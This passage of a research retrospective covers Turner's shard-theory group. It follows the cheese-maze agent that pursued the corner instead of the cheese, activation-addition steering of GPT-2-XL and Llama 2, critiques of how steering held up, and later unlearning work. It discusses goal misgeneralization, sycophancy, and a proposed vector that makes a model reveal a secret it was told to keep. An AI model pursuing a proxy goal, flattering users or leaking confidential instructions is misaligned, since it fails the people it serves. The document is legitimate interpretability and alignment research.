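Most of the evidence favors the reader's description. Subtracting the cheese vector usually works like hiding the cheese, and the swapping test shows that the 11 channels mainly encode the cheese's location. The top-right vector looks more like a motive, and the group suspected that it raised the priority of going to the corner. But Turner had made the vector by opening a path in the maze, so it might partly encode the presence of a path.

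In September 2024 someone outside the group tested the same network in mazes with no inner walls and also found that it could represent the cheese without acting on it. Activations in almost every layer showed whether cheese was present, wherever the mouse was, but the cheese affected the mouse's moves only when the mouse was close to it. The layers that responded strongly to closeness came after the one containing channel 55, so if the network has something like a cheese motive, it may be in a part that the group did not edit. The evidence is limited because mazes without inner walls are very unlike the training mazes, and the experimenter did not alter the later layers to test their effect.

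The maze network may also have developed dedicated cheese channels because it had only one object to find. In a similar game where the agent had to collect three keys and then a gem, a smaller network used the same channels for all four objects, with a different level of activation for each.

### Would a better-trained mouse just want cheese?

Someone also argued under the March post that the mouse refutes the idea that training picks out whichever goal earns the most reward. Reaching the corner did not earn the reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 region, so a network selected purely for reward should always go for the cheese. Someone replied that nobody really believes such a strict version of the idea, since it would predict that networks memorize their training data.

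A reader of the April statistics raised a more serious objection, which was that the mouse's mixed behavior came from poor training. The reader thought it would become a pure cheese-finder if it were trained with a stronger learning algorithm, or with cheese in the bottom-right corner as well. The team replied that the network was already good at its task and at least four times larger than it needed to be. Mini had trained new networks that behaved similarly. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the top right instead of to the cheese. But the team accepted that scattering the cheese over 25 squares around the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

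Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the cheese in a larger region during training made the mouse better at getting cheese outside it, but that the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used similar mazes, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. With methods that look for mazes where the mouse does much worse than it could, and train it on those more often, 1% was enough to stop it from doing this.

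Both sides were partly right. Better training can produce a mouse that goes for the cheese, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce mixed goals. But ordinary training left the wrong goal in place even when one maze in a hundred discouraged it, so the problem is not limited to mazes where the cheese never moves.

The team also thought that networks of this type were unlikely to learn an explicit search for the best path without substantial changes to their design. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes later research on an agent that did learn to plan, by searching both forward from its position and backward from its goal. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone building the planning in, though not that the maze network could have become one, since the agent worked in a different environment. The reader expected shard theory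 to do worse on planners.

It is also unclear whether even this mouse needs a shard-like description. The group thought the mouse's behavior was easier to describe as several influences whose strength depends on the situation than as the pursuit of one fixed goal. But it came up with a fairly simple alternative, in which the mouse gets some value on every turn from being near the corner, gets extra value from the cheese, cares less about later turns, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The group doubted that this would predict the mouse's behavior well, but had not tested it.

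Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related question on other maze agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes, and gave some of them a second object as the goal halfway through training. They tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects. They then fitted a single score to each object, leaving out some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out. That is roughly what one would expect from an agent with one consistent set of preferences.

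This is less of a problem for shard theory than it may seem, because an agent could have consistent preferences on average and still choose differently depending on where the objects are. Brown and Young ran 100 mazes for each pair of objects and counted how often the agent reached each one first, which averages out the distances and positions that strongly affected what Turner's mouse did. They also found that agents kept some of their attraction to the features of their first goal after training on a second. Udell had hoped to predict an agent's values from its training, and Brown and Young did this with some success, using a model inspired by psychological research on how animals learn associations.

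## From the maze to language models, 2023 and after

On May 13, 2023, two months after its first maze post, Turner's group reported that similar arithmetic could steer GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The group compared short pieces of text instead of mazes. Turner led the project, working with MacDiarmid, Udell, Thiergart and Mini.

### Adding one prompt to another

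A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, GPT-2-XL keeps a list of 1,600 numbers called a residual stream, and each of its 48 layers reads these numbers and adds to their values. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

To steer the model's response to a prompt, the group first ran the model on a different prompt and saved the residual streams just before a chosen layer. They multiplied these by a coefficient that sets the strength of the effect. Then they ran the model on the original prompt, added the scaled values to the residual streams at the same layer, and let the forward pass continue.

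In its worked example, the group treats each residual stream as if it were a single number. GPT-2-XL processes "I love dogs" as a start marker followed by three words. Just before layer 6, the numbers for the three words are 20, 35 and 5. For the prompt "wedding", the numbers there are −10 for the start marker and 36 for the word. Adding these to the front of "I love dogs" lowers the start marker's number by 10 and raises the number for "I" from 20 to 56. The numbers for "love" and "dogs" don't change there, but later layers pass information from earlier words to later ones, so the addition can still affect the model's output. With a coefficient of 2, the group would add −20 and 72 instead.

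The method worked better with a pair of prompts, one for the property the group wanted and one for its opposite or for a blank space. If *h* stands for the activations of the prompt being steered, the new activations are:

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations of the two paired prompts at the same layer, and *c* is the coefficient. The start marker has the same activations in both prompts, so these cancel out and only the later positions change.

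### What worked and what failed

The group's opening example used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The ordinary model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Other vectors made the output angrier or produced the claim that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison.

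The group said it had chosen these examples selectively. The first was the best of 30 completions, because the group wanted a striking change without profanity, and the rest were the best of three. In *Activation Addition*, the paper that followed in August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added that they had left out one of 12 vectors because its first three completions were unimpressive. They also had someone choose new settings for generating text without knowing the original ones, and the examples still worked. The paper calls this person an external researcher, but it was apparently Grietzer.

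Some vectors failed. The group tried for about an hour but could not find one that made the model write in French. Its attempt with "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English text explaining that "the 'appelle' is a mare". Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not make the model's output loving. The group also could not add a conditional instruction, such as following the word "goose" with a special phrase.

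Small details also mattered in ways the group could not explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but a lowercase version had little effect, even though its values were about as large. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 made the model produce gibberish, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. Thiergart tested where in the prompt to add a wedding vector and found that adding it later had more effect, but adding it at the end made the output ungrammatical.

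To check that steering did not damage the model, the group measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It had GPT-4 write about trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split the text into sentences and added a "weddings" vector before layer 16. Perplexity fell to 0.875 times its normal level on the wedding sentences and was 0.994 times normal on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so it helped the model about as much on the wedding sentences but made its predictions worse on the others.

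This is good evidence that the vector does something different from inserting an extra word. It isn't evidence that steering beats prompting, because, as the group pointed out, a sensible person would write a prompt asking the model to talk about weddings a lot. The results were also for a small coefficient. Coefficients above 3 at that layer began to impair the model, and the group thought some of its more dramatic examples had probably impaired it too.

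### What was new, and what it had to do with shards

Researchers had added steering vectors to language models before, but had found them by optimization. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues started with random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them until a small version of GPT-2 produced a chosen sentence. Turner's group needed only two forward passes and a subtraction to compute a vector, so it could try a new one in minutes. The group claimed to be the first to steer a language model this way.

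Researchers had used the same subtraction years earlier to make image generators produce smiling faces, by adding the average difference between smiling and unsmiling ones. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making language models more truthful, though theirs needed dozens of labeled examples. The group's contribution was to show that arithmetic this crude works on a language model, with vectors made from as few as two prompts.

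Julian Schulz, who commented on the work, explained why shard theory would lead someone to try this. A network's weights hold its general tendencies, while its activations hold information about its present situation. If the situation determines which shards are active, then the network's current goal should show up in the activations, and changing the activations could change the goal.

The GPT-2-XL results hardly test this argument, because the group steered the model toward a topic, weddings, rather than a goal. The group acknowledged that its method might allow only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". Turner described a harder test, which he credited to Tristan Hume. Researchers would tell a model to keep a secret, then find an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes the model reveal it. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight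 months.

### The paper and its revisions

The group used to call its method "algebraic value editing". When it announced the August paper, it said it had switched to "activation addition", or ActAdd, because the old name was "more assumption-laden". The old name implied that the edits changed a model's values, and a reader of the maze results had questioned whether they did.

Gavin Leech, a researcher at the University of Bristol who had not worked on the May post, wrote most of the paper's text and designed new experiments. Adding a wedding vector before layer 6 raised the share of the model's continuations of one prompt that contained a wedding word from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to 29,774 general-knowledge questions. These tests all used the wedding vector, so they did not show how well the method worked in general. Turner and colleagues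 revised the paper, probably in November 2023, to add replications on two larger models, Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B. They described the Llama experiments as informal.

In 2024 Juan Vazquez of Arb Research joined the paper as an author and ran tests on newer models. The paper now claimed state-of-the-art results for reducing toxic language and for turning negative text positive. Its own figures only weakly supported the second claim. ActAdd succeeded 66.9% of the time and a rival method, PREADD, 62.4%, but ActAdd was running on LLaMA-3 and PREADD on OPT, an older model. On OPT, ActAdd succeeded only 56.4% of the time. PREADD was also well ahead at turning positive text negative.

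A version for the ICLR 2025 conference, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, withdrew the claim. It explained that stronger methods had come out since and that ActAdd did not reliably do better across datasets. It compared ActAdd with several rivals, of which the best combined the outputs of several models with a classifier:

| Test | Unsteered | ActAdd | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
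| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity on posts from the /pol/ message board (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | 20.7% | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | 20.0% | 34.9% | 45.9% |

ActAdd had a real effect on sentiment, but it made the text much less fluent. On the /pol/ posts, its disfluency score rose from 19.3 to 48.0, while no rival method scored above 23. The wedding example also made steering look more effective than it generally was. Across a range of topics, steering raised the share of relevant completions by only 5 to 25 percentage points, though this test used a different measure of success.

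The new abstract also added "sometimes" before "preserving" in an earlier version's claim that ActAdd worked "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". MATS still displayed the earlier abstract, with its state-of-the-art claim, in August 2026.

### Summer 2023 and the Llama 2 paper

MATS 4.0 ran in the summer of 2023 with 15 mentors. It admitted 69 of its 461 applicants to the training phase in June, and 60 scholars went on to do research from July 10 to September 1. Ten mentors returned from the winter program, including Turner, Wentworth, Krakovna and Evan Hubinger.

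No public record seems to show who was in Turner's stream that summer. MATS mentions activation engineering among the cohort's research areas but does not say which scholars worked with which mentor. None of the papers it lists for the cohort has Turner as an author.

The best-known paper to build on the group's work came from that summer, but credit for it is hard to assign. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, introduced a method usually called CAA. ActAdd takes the difference between one pair of prompts, whereas CAA averages the differences over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. Averaging should cancel out the quirks of any particular pair. CAA then adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In May, Turner's group had suggested averaging but had not yet tried it.

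Team Shard counts the paper among its achievements. MATS lists it under the winter 2022–23 cohort and names four of its six authors as MATS participants: Nick Gabrieli, Nina Panickssery, Meg Tong and Schulz, who had explained the link between steering and shard theory. Panickssery, the lead author, published the paper under the name Rimsky. But MATS's profile of her places her in the summer 2023 cohort, with Hubinger as her mentor, and describes the paper as a result of that program.

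The profile is more likely to be right. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page dates Panickssery's post on steering a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to August 9, in the middle of the summer research phase. Some of the other authors may have been winter scholars, which would explain the filing. Hubinger and Turner are the last two authors, and the method clearly grew out of what Turner's group had done. But Hubinger was the lead author's mentor, and calling the paper a Team Shard result leaves that out. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

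### How steering has held up

Rimsky and colleagues found that CAA could change the behavior of Llama 2 Chat even when the model had already been finetuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or given instructions in the system prompt. They reported little loss of ability. Later studies of steering have been less encouraging.

Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that vectors made from contrasting examples worked reliably only in contexts similar to those examples. Using more than about 80 examples helped little, and carefully chosen inputs could reverse the intended effect. Steering also raised perplexity, although larger models were less affected. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, which discusses work by two research groups, likewise reports that many methods are unreliable under more thorough testing.

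Results also vary from model to model. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that several steering approaches failed to improve many models and sometimes made them worse. It attributed this to basic flaws in the assumptions behind the methods. The paper studied steering more broadly, so its results are weaker evidence about ActAdd, but they suggest that success on GPT-2-XL and a few other models was never a good guide to results on other models.

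For most users, the alternative to steering is prompting, which is easier and doesn't require access to a model's activations. On the film reviews, ActAdd did better than a simple prompt, which succeeded about a quarter of the time in each direction, but the prompted text was almost as fluent as normal. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of methods that change a model's internal representations, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) still wrote only that such methods "may" give more effective and flexible control than prompting and finetuning.

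Turner's own later result favored prompting over steering. At Google DeepMind, he and his colleagues used optimization to train steering vectors, a more elaborate method than ActAdd's, and the vectors made early Gemini 1.5 models more truthful. Prompting then worked much better on the next version of the models, the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project.

Researchers have kept working on activation steering. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (February 2026) cites ActAdd along with newer work on vectors that adapt to the input, steering only selected layers, and controlling several behaviors at once. The citation suggests that ActAdd has been influential, but it is little evidence of how well the original method works.

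As of August 17, 2026, MATS counted 671 citations for the Llama 2 paper, 475 for the ActAdd paper and 22 for the maze paper. For comparison, it counted 924 for a representation engineering paper that two scholars from the summer 2023 cohort helped write. The maze paper was the most closely related to shard theory but drew by far the least attention. Other researchers mostly adopted the group's technique for controlling language models, which they could use without taking a position on shard theory.

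Turner has kept running the stream, with Alex Cloud as co-mentor, and much of its later work concerns what models learn during training. In 2024, Cloud, Turner and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which limits which parts of a network each kind of training data can change. Researchers can then remove an unwanted ability by deleting the part that holds it. The stream has also worked on unlearning by distillation, in which researchers suppress an ability in one model and then train a fresh model to imitate the first. This makes the ability harder to restore. The stream still lists formalizing shard theory as an open project.
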